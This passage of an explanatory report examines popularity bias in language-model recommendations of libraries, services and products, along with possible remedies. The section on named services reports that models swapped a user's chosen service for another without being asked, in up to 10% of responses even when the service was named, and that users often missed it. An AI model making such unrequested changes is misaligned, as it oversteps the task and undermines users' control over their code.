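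When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper products or generics, the recommendations moved somewhat in that direction but stayed concentrated on a few products. For a patient who has to pay the full price, that instruction should settle the choice between two products with the same ingredient. A model that still recommends the expensive brand is at fault because it ignores decisive evidence, like the model in the earlier example that kept to the popular tool.

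### Security, speed and upkeep of software

The drug estimate relies on the products having the same ingredient and known prices. Comparable facts are rarely available for software. Polars and pandas are both free, so recommending one over the other costs the user nothing at first. Any harm would appear later, as slow programs, security flaws or extra work. Researchers could compare prices for paid cloud services, and this is worth doing because the models concentrate their recommendations on a few providers.

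Twist and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Amplifying measured which software models pick, but they did not run the finished programs for months to see whether other picks would have served users better. Some of their results point to possible harms. An unnecessary import of NumPy adds a library that someone has to keep up to date, and an unrequested change of service can break a working program. The studies do not report how much time or money users lost to these problems.

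Slower code would be the easiest of these harms to measure. A tester could write the same program with each library, run both versions on tables of different sizes, and record the time and memory they use. The sizes should match the tables users have, because a library that is ten times as fast makes no noticeable difference on a table that either library can process in a few milliseconds.

Security is harder to judge, and counting known flaws can mislead. Researchers and attackers spend more time on popular libraries, so a popular library may have more known flaws than an obscure one that nobody has inspected. A better measure would be how long reported flaws go unfixed. A tester could also check whether the model installs an outdated version with a known flaw, which could happen even when the model picks the right library.

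Maintenance takes the longest to study. Researchers could randomly assign similar new projects to use either the model's default library or the one an expert panel prefers, then record maintenance hours over several years. Random assignment is necessary because projects that use newer libraries may also have more skilled developers, who would need fewer hours with any library.

Concentration creates another risk that no single user would notice. Suppose 1,000 companies choose between two equally good libraries, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw. If they all use the same library, there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw affects all 1,000. If they split evenly, and flaws in the two libraries are independent, that chance falls to 0.01%, but there is about a 2% chance that a flaw affects 500 of them. The expected number of affected companies is ten a year in both cases, so spreading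 the picks makes a disaster less likely but doesn't reduce the average company's risk.

The argument for variety weakens if concentration improves the library. A library with twice as many users may attract more people who find and repair its flaws, which could lower the 1%. Whether that reduction is large enough to justify the risk of simultaneous failure depends on the particular library and cannot be determined from how often a model picks it.

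### Exposure for makers of lesser-known options

A recommendation that serves users well can still seem unfair to the people who make the alternatives. Lichtenberg and colleagues argue that a system may recommend popular items more often if they really are more relevant to the user, and they reject the standard of giving popular and unpopular options equal exposure. They compare their view to *equality of opportunity*, which here means that a suitable option should have the same chance of being recommended whether it is popular or not.

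Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, pandas is the better choice in 800 and Polars in 200. A model picks pandas in 760 of the 800 (95%) and Polars in 80 of the 200 (40%). The developers of Polars can fairly complain about that gap. If the model instead picked Polars in 190 of the 200, the gap would vanish, but Polars would still receive only 23% of all picks, including the 40 where pandas was the better choice.

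Most existing software tests can't measure this gap because they don't establish which option was better for each request. The models didn't use Polars in their code for small tasks, for example, but that doesn't show how often they should have. The skincare experiment gives clearer evidence because the invented brands differed from the real one only in name, yet the models never recommended them. A product launched today is in a similar position, since the training data contains no text about it. Newly approved products were also at a disadvantage in the drug study.

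In a test by Tang and colleagues, models chose among research papers, one of which had been fixed in advance as the best. When the prompt claimed that a worse paper was popular, the models picked the best one less often. With each such error, the researchers who wrote the best paper lose a recommendation. The test measures the effect of a label in the prompt, so it does not show how often models favour famous papers or scholars without one. If they do, the effect could build on itself faster than it does for libraries, because a recommended paper may gain citations, and readers treat citations as a sign of quality.

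Makers can also influence how often their items are recommended. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that subtly change an item's description so that a recommender promotes or demotes it. Systems that rely on language models are especially vulnerable. A lesser-known maker with an honest description could therefore lose recommendations both to a famous rival and to an obscure one that has manipulated its description.

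Researchers have measured lost exposure, but lost income is so far mostly a prediction. Lichtenberg and colleagues say popularity bias could bore users, lead platforms to recommend what people would have bought anyway, and keep new artists out of the market. They give these harms as reasons for studying the bias, and their experiment did not test any of them. To show economic harm in software, a researcher would need to find out whether libraries that models rarely recommend lose users or funding compared with similar libraries that models recommend often.

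### When recommendations become training data

Over time, a model's picks could change what is popular, because they end up in published code that later models learn from. Language models inside shops and video platforms can also learn from clicks, as older recommenders do. Wang and colleagues name two systems already in use, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and OneRec, from the video company Kuaishou. They also describe recommenders trained on records of user behaviour invented by a language model to fill gaps in the data, so the model's output becomes training data without any user in between.

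Whether the loop locks in the leading library depends on how many people follow the model's default. Let x be the share of pandas in the code that a model learns from, and suppose that the model exaggerates majorities as it would if the temperature were halved. If a fraction m of new code follows the model's picks and the other developers choose pandas with probability h, the share in the next generation's training code is

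x′ = m × x² / (x² + (1 − x)²) + (1 − m) × h

In this invented example, pandas starts at 80%, but 60% of the developers who choose for themselves prefer Polars, so h is 0.4. Each new model trains only on code written since the previous one. After many generations, the shares settle at these values:

| New code that follows the model's picks | pandas share of all new code | pandas share of the model's picks |
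|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | Over 99% |

When half of new code follows the model, the library that most independent developers prefer still wins. When 70% does, pandas keeps its lead indefinitely, even though most of those developers prefer Polars. A small change in how people use models can therefore change which library wins.

The loop would also make popularity less useful as evidence of quality. In the 70% case, pandas has three quarters of all new code, which an outsider would take as strong support from developers, but only 40% of those who decided for themselves chose it. Anyone judging pandas by its popularity would mostly be counting the model's earlier recommendations.

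The example leaves out much that could slow or break the loop. Old code remains in the training data, companies select what their models learn from, and post-training can change the picks. Coding agents also rarely add libraries to existing projects, so much of their code repeats the developers' earlier choices rather than the model's default. So the real value of m is probably lower than the share of code that models write.

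In simulations of recommender systems, popularity bias can grow and exposure can become more polarised when language models supply part of the data or the recommendations and later versions train on the results. The simulations show that this feedback loop is possible. They don't establish how fast it would run among real developers, because simulated users respond as the researchers program them to and the simulations use standard recommendation benchmarks rather than software projects.

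The evidence so far doesn't suggest that newer tools are locked out. Polars was gaining GitHub stars faster than pandas while models left it out of their code for small tasks, though it might have grown even faster if they had used it. Newer models also don't always choose the incumbent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, always picked Drizzle over the older Prisma. A feedback loop through training data can entrench a favourite only if successive models keep favouring it, and in this case the favourite changed between two models from the same company.

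## Getting recommendations that fit the task

A better recommendation suits the task better, and sometimes a familiar option such as pandas is still the best fit. Users can change only the request and the information they send with it. Developers who build a product around a model can also filter the options, make the final choice outside the model or adjust its probabilities. These stronger remedies can do more harm if they rest on a wrong assumption, for instance that all the options are equally good.

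### Requirements, criteria and alternatives

The easiest remedy is to state the requirements that could decide the choice. "200 million rows on a computer with 16 GB of memory" gives the model much more to check each library against than "it has to be fast." A user who doesn't know which requirements matter can ask for the criteria first, then for several candidates judged by those criteria, and only then for a pick. If the model names pandas first, the criteria it lists afterward may only justify that choice.

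Twist and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, on the five projects for which they consider Python a poor choice. They added one of three instructions to the request: think step by step about the language, double-check the reasoning for the choice, or list the best languages in order and then use the list. The table shows how often the model wrote the code in the language it had ranked first when asked separately for advice.

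| Model and project | Ranked first | No instruction | Step by step | Double-check | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, web server | Go | 2% | 77% | 47% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini, graphical application | JavaScript | 72% | 84% | 50% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trading platform | C++ | 0% | 88% | 66% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, parallel library | C++ | 1% | 20% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini, command-line program | C | 23% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
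| Qwen, web server | Go | 0% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen, graphical application | C# | 0% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen, trading platform | C++ | 0% | 89% | 35% | 96% |
| Qwen, parallel library | C++ | 100% | 42% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen, command-line program | C | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

Listing the languages first worked best, raising the average from 30% to 79%. Across the three instructions, the top-ranked language was the most used in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 without them. When the models listed languages first, Python appeared in at most 10% of the responses for any project.

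The parallel library remained a problem. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote it in Rust, its second choice, and Qwen used C++ less often than before, although its original rate of 100% had already proved unstable in the repeat runs. Qwen also kept writing the graphical application in Dart, which it had ranked sixth. That mismatch is smaller than it looks, because Qwen had ranked Flutter third, and Flutter uses Dart.

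These instructions make a model's code match its own advice, so they help only when the advice is better than the default. All eight models in the main study recommended and used SQLAlchemy for the database project, so a list would probably not have changed their choice. If familiarity also affects which libraries a model can recall, its list will leave out the same libraries it overlooks when choosing without one. Twist and colleagues tested the instructions only on the choice of programming language, and the two models they tested are now old.

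A user can also ask for reasons against the model's favourite. The closest instruction tested was to double-check, which was the least effective of the three. GPT-4o-mini still wrote the web server in JavaScript in 53% of its responses. A more specific question may work better, such as what would make pandas fail on this task and how to test for it. A model can produce plausible objections to any library, so an objection should count only after the user has checked it.

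General warnings about popularity do little to improve accuracy. When Abdallah and colleagues told four open models that popular options might be wrong, accuracy in the popular trap changed by between −4.2 and +2.8 percentage points. Such a warning adds no information about which option is right. Giving Llama-3-8B five or ten solved examples raised its accuracy by only one or two points.

### Instructions about fairness and named services

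Zhang and colleagues tested seven instructions on the seven models in their study of service providers, using 20 prompts for new code and 200 with existing code. The table gives averages over the models. A lower Gini index means the picks were spread more evenly over providers.

| Added instruction | Gini index for new code | Responses that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 29.9% |
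| Think step by step | 0.87 | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 0.87 | 41.3% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 0.87 | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 0.87 | 43.7% |
| Write five versions with different services | 0.76 | – |
| Do not change the service | – | 19.9% |
| Use the service named in the instruction | – | 10.0% |

For new code, only asking for five versions reduced concentration. The index stayed high even then, but it may understate the benefit. If 20 providers appear in a scenario and the model always offers the same five, the index is 0.75, but the user now has five options to compare. Writing five programs uses far more tokens than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that users would want so much duplicate code. Asking for five provider names with a sentence on each would use fewer tokens, but they did not test that.

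The replacement rates are far above the usual 2.0% because Zhang and colleagues tried to draw half of the existing-code prompts from those that had already triggered a replacement. Some of those replacements were probably one-offs, so rerunning the same prompts unchanged might have produced fewer. The small drop with step-by-step reasoning may therefore have nothing to do with the reasoning.

The same selection makes the increase under the fairness instructions more surprising. The instruction to answer quickly had the same effect, so the increase can't be due only to models reading a call for fairness as a reason to reconsider the provider. A developer who wants to keep a service should name it. Naming it cut the rate by about 20 percentage points, twice as much as a general request not to change the service.

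Even when the prompt named the service, models replaced it in 10% of responses to these difficult prompts, and people often miss such replacements. In Zhang and colleagues' human study, participants accepted a response in which the model had replaced the service in 87% of votes. A short program that compares the imports before and after an edit would catch most of these changes.

### Search and documentation

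Search can find libraries that are too new or too obscure for the model to recall. The software runs a query and adds text from the results to the prompt. If a page explains that a little-known library can process tables larger than the computer's memory, the model can use that information without having learned it in training.

However, the model usually writes the query itself and can include names it remembers. To find a tool for a very large table, it might search for "pandas large dataset" or "pandas vs Polars", which will mostly return pages about those two libraries. A query such as "Python process table larger than memory" can also return pages about other libraries.

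In a hypothetical example, a suitable but obscure library appears in the results of 10% of queries that name a famous library and 60% of queries that give only the requirements. If the model names a famous library in 70% of its queries, only 25% of its queries will return the obscure one (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6). When the results don't include the library, the model can't choose it from them, however fairly it weighs the options. Searching by requirements alone would make the library appear in 60% of queries.

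A user can ask the model to search by requirements before it names any product, and to show its queries. A tester can count the product names that appear in the queries but not in the user's request. Queries without added product names don't remove popularity bias altogether, because search engines often favour pages that many other sites link to.

A user who already has a shortlist can give the model documentation for each candidate instead of having it search. This works best when the model gets the same kinds of facts about every candidate, such as licence, latest release and memory use. Otherwise the wording of a description can sway the model, as it did when Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of services. Makers also have little reason to mention their product's weaknesses in its documentation.

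Still, documentation does not reliably balance a model's choices, as Catal and colleagues found with cloud providers, and an agent may not open the files.

### Filtering the options and choosing at random

When several services can do the same job, a builder can take the final choice away from the model. Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and the list of services and return only those that could do the job. A program then drew one of these at random and passed it to the main model as the only choice. With GPT-4.1 mini as the main model, this removed most of the bias:

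| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Position | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Combined | 0.380 | 0.094 |

The filter requires an additional call to a small model for each request. The main risk is that it makes mistakes, so Blankenstein and colleagues tested it separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight services, of which two to five were suitable. Of the services the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it kept only 88.6% of all the suitable ones. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

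The 88.6% is an average, so it doesn't show which services the filter drops and can't support Blankenstein and colleagues' view that the filter itself is not biased on average. In the 300 requests with two suitable services, the filter kept both 54% of the time and, as the published figures imply, exactly one the other 46%. When it kept only one, the random draw had no alternative, so the filter determined the recommendation. If the filter usually drops the less familiar service, the bias has only moved from one model to another. A builder should therefore count how often the filter drops each service.

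Choosing at random makes sense only if the options are equivalent. In the earlier example where pandas suited 84% of users, a random choice would be right only half the time. If the options differ in a way that matters and is easy to check, the program should choose based on that difference after filtering. For two medicines with the same ingredient, it could choose the cheaper one. A coding agent should also make the random choice only once per project and record the result, or it might use two different services for the same job.

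### Dividing out popularity

With access to a model's probabilities for a list of options, a builder can correct the pick without another call to the model. As in the correction by Zhao and colleagues, dividing each probability by an estimated prior leaves the apparent fit. In this invented example, the first option is the most popular:

| Option | Model's probability | Estimated prior | Probability divided by prior | Rescaled to 100% |
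|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 13% |

The pick moves from the first option to the second. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the prior reflects how often each option is right. If all four options are equally likely to be right before anyone reads the request, the prior of 0.6 is pure bias, and the correction raises the chance of a right pick from 23% to 38%. But if the first option is the best answer to 60% of such requests, the original probabilities were accurate, and the correction lowers the chance from 55% to 30%.

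The possible loss of 25 percentage points is larger than the possible gain of 15. If these are the only two possibilities, the builder should make this correction only when at least 63% sure that the prior is pure bias. It is hard to be that sure about well-known libraries, because users often have good reasons to prefer them.

Abdallah and colleagues developed a method of this kind, *PopDebias*, for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't literally divide by a prior, but reduces each option's probability in proportion to its popularity:

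1. It scores the popularity of each option from Wikipedia page views.
2. It estimates the strength of the bias, b, from the model's confidence and from the popularity of its pick and the other options. A small statistical model makes this estimate, after training on questions with known answers (by default, 10% of the data).
3. It gives each option the weight w_i = 1 − b × Pop_i / Pop_max, where Pop_i is the option's popularity and Pop_max is the highest in the list.
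4. It multiplies each probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. It moves all the probabilities part of the way towards equal shares, which makes the model less overconfident but normally leaves the same option in the lead.

In their worked example, the right answer is C and b is 0.732. The last column shows the result of step 4.

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
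|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.221 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.298 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.211 |

The pick moves from A to C, but it would have stayed at A if b were below about 0.62. The correction would have made the same change even if A had been the right answer, and it would then have introduced an error.

### How far the gains from PopDebias can be trusted

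Averaged over 22 models and four question sets, PopDebias raised accuracy in every version of the questions:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Popular trap | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| None of the above | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| Baseline | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Reverse | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The gain of 32 percentage points in the popular trap is much less impressive than it seems. The right answer there is always the least popular option, so a program could score close to 100% by picking that option and ignoring the question. Any method that moves picks away from popular options will do well on such a test. The baseline is fairer, but most of its right answers are also obscure, which again favours the method.

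The reverse version should reveal any harm from PopDebias, because its right answers are supposed to be the most popular options. PopDebias makes a small gain there, and Abdallah and colleagues conclude from this that it corrects only when popularity conflicts with the truth. But the published averages combine genuine reverse questions with substitutes from the baseline, where PopDebias gains about 7 points. If it gained as much on the substitutes and they made up more than about 35% of the reverse questions, accuracy on the genuine ones must have fallen.

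PopDebias is also hard to apply to software. It needs a fixed list of options and the model's probability for each, but most commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Someone also has to supply requests for which the best library is known. If pandas is the best choice for most of those requests, the estimated bias should be small and the method should rarely change the pick. A builder who calibrated it on PopMCQ's obscure answers would push users away from popular libraries that suit them.

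### An attempt with Java libraries

In *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs* (2025), Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues tested ways to reduce popularity bias in software recommendations. They asked three Llama models to suggest Java libraries for existing GitHub projects, and most versions of the prompt included an instruction to avoid popular libraries. Some set-ups added example projects, earlier conversation, a penalty for popular libraries or further training.

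*Precision* is the share of suggested libraries that the project used, and *recall* is the share of the project's libraries that the model suggested. *Coverage* is the share of all available libraries that the model suggested at least once. The *novelty* score is higher when the correct suggestions are less popular.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 0.12 | 0.08 | 26% | 15% |
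| Llama 2 13B, examples | 0.17 | 0.12 | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B, examples and earlier conversation | 0.24 | 0.16 | 34% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 0.47 | 0.20 | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples and penalty | 0.67 | 0.16 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples, penalty and further training | 0.45 | 0.17 | 55% | 60% |

Di Sipio and colleagues conclude that these models cannot solve the problem, even with the added techniques. No set-up found more than a fifth of the libraries that the projects used. Switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3 helped more than any of the techniques, although the Llama 3 set-up also left out the earlier conversation.

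The penalty reduced variety, which it was meant to increase. Precision rose from 0.47 to 0.67, but coverage fell from 58% to 40% and novelty from 40% to 10%. One possible reason is that the penalty favored popular libraries by mistake. Its score is 1 / (popularity rank + 1), which is largest for the most popular library if rank 1 means the most popular. Multiplying a library's chances by that score would then promote popular libraries. The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the score worked this way.

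Further training raised novelty to 60%, but precision fell back to 0.45. This fall is hard to interpret because a library counts as correct only if the developers had already chosen it. A suitable but obscure library they had never heard of counts as a mistake, so the measure favours popular suggestions.

Telling a model to avoid popular libraries can also lead it to invent names. In one list of suggestions that Di Sipio and colleagues print, the web framework Javalin has the publisher name org.bitbucket.direvtor instead of its real one, io.javalin. An attacker could register an invented name and publish harmful code under it, so users should look up every unfamiliar library in the official package index before installing it. Di Sipio and colleagues suggest giving the models retrieved information about libraries as a next step but have not tested this.

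### Guidelines that leave out popularity

Instead of penalising popular options, a builder can try to remove popularity from the reasons the model works with. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, do this for films, CDs and books with a method called *NPRec*. A language model first reads users' histories and writes short guidelines about their tastes. A smaller model then estimates how well each guideline fits a particular user and item. It repeats the estimate with the user and the item blanked out, so that only the item's popularity remains, and subtracts the second result:

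score = fit(user, item, popularity) − β × fit(blank, blank, popularity)

The parameter β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 1 and the guideline "likes big-budget action films" scores 0.8 for a user but 0.7 from popularity alone, which leaves 0.1 after subtraction. The guideline "likes slow family dramas" scores 0.5 for the user and 0.1 from popularity, which leaves 0.4. The second guideline is more specific to this user, so NPRec gives it to the language model, which makes the recommendation.

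In the tests, the model picked from 20 items, two of which the user had chosen. With NPRec, GPT-3.5's first choice was one of those two 36% of the time for films, up from 24% with a plain prompt. The rate rose from 20% to 26% for CDs and from 27% to 31% for books. Much of this gain may come from having guidelines at all. Without the subtraction, the share of correct items among the top two recommendations fell from 35% to 25% for films, but by only one or two percentage points for CDs and books.

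NPRec's effect on the popularity of recommended items is less clear. Li and colleagues report that it recommends less popular items than standard language-model methods, but their popularity comparison omits the same model without guidelines. Two rival methods, which require further training of the language model, recommended less popular items than NPRec on average in all three collections. For films, a typical NPRec recommendation had about 32 recorded uses, compared with 19 for one of the rivals. However, NPRec was usually more accurate than both.

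Li and colleagues did not test technical choices, and a single request for a library comes with no history to learn from. A development team could instead write its own guidelines, such as "our servers have little memory" or "new staff must be able to maintain this within a week". These would direct the model to the team's needs without anyone having to estimate a popularity prior.

### Checking one library recommendation

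In this invented example, a team needs a program that adds up each shop's sales every night. The sales table has 200 million rows and ten columns of numbers, the computer has 16 GB of memory, and the program must finish within an hour. The team's other programs use pandas, and a coding assistant recommends pandas for this one too.

Before testing anything, the team writes down how it will choose a library. The library must fit within the available memory and finish within an hour. If more than one passes, the team will keep the one it already knows. Writing the rule first prevents anyone from choosing the criteria to suit a favourite.

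The team then sends the request 20 times in fresh conversations without any details, and the model picks pandas every time. When the team adds the size of the table and the memory limit, the model picks pandas 11 times and Polars 9 times. The details clearly affect the model's picks, but the split is too even to settle the choice. The team then searches by requirements and finds other candidates. It confirms that each one exists in the package index, has a suitable licence and had a recent release, and decides that only Polars is worth testing against pandas.

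A quick calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Each number takes 8 bytes, so the whole table needs 200 million × 10 × 8 bytes = 16 GB, which would fill the memory before the program had done any work. But the nightly totals use only two columns, which need 3.2 GB. The team runs three versions on the real data:

| Version | Peak memory | Time | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, all ten columns | Over 16 GB | Crashes | No |
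| pandas, two columns | 8 GB | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Polars, two columns | 4 GB | 1 minute | Yes |

The assistant's original program would have crashed because it loaded all ten columns, and the team could easily have blamed the recommendation of pandas. Changing one line to read only two columns solves the problem. Polars is faster, but finishing five minutes sooner doesn't matter for a program that runs overnight, so the team follows its own rule and keeps pandas.

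The answer would change if the program had to finish within two minutes or needed all ten columns, because Polars can process a table in batches instead of loading it all at once. The team writes the decision and these two conditions into its coding agent's instructions, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually follow a written rule even where existing code conflicts with it.
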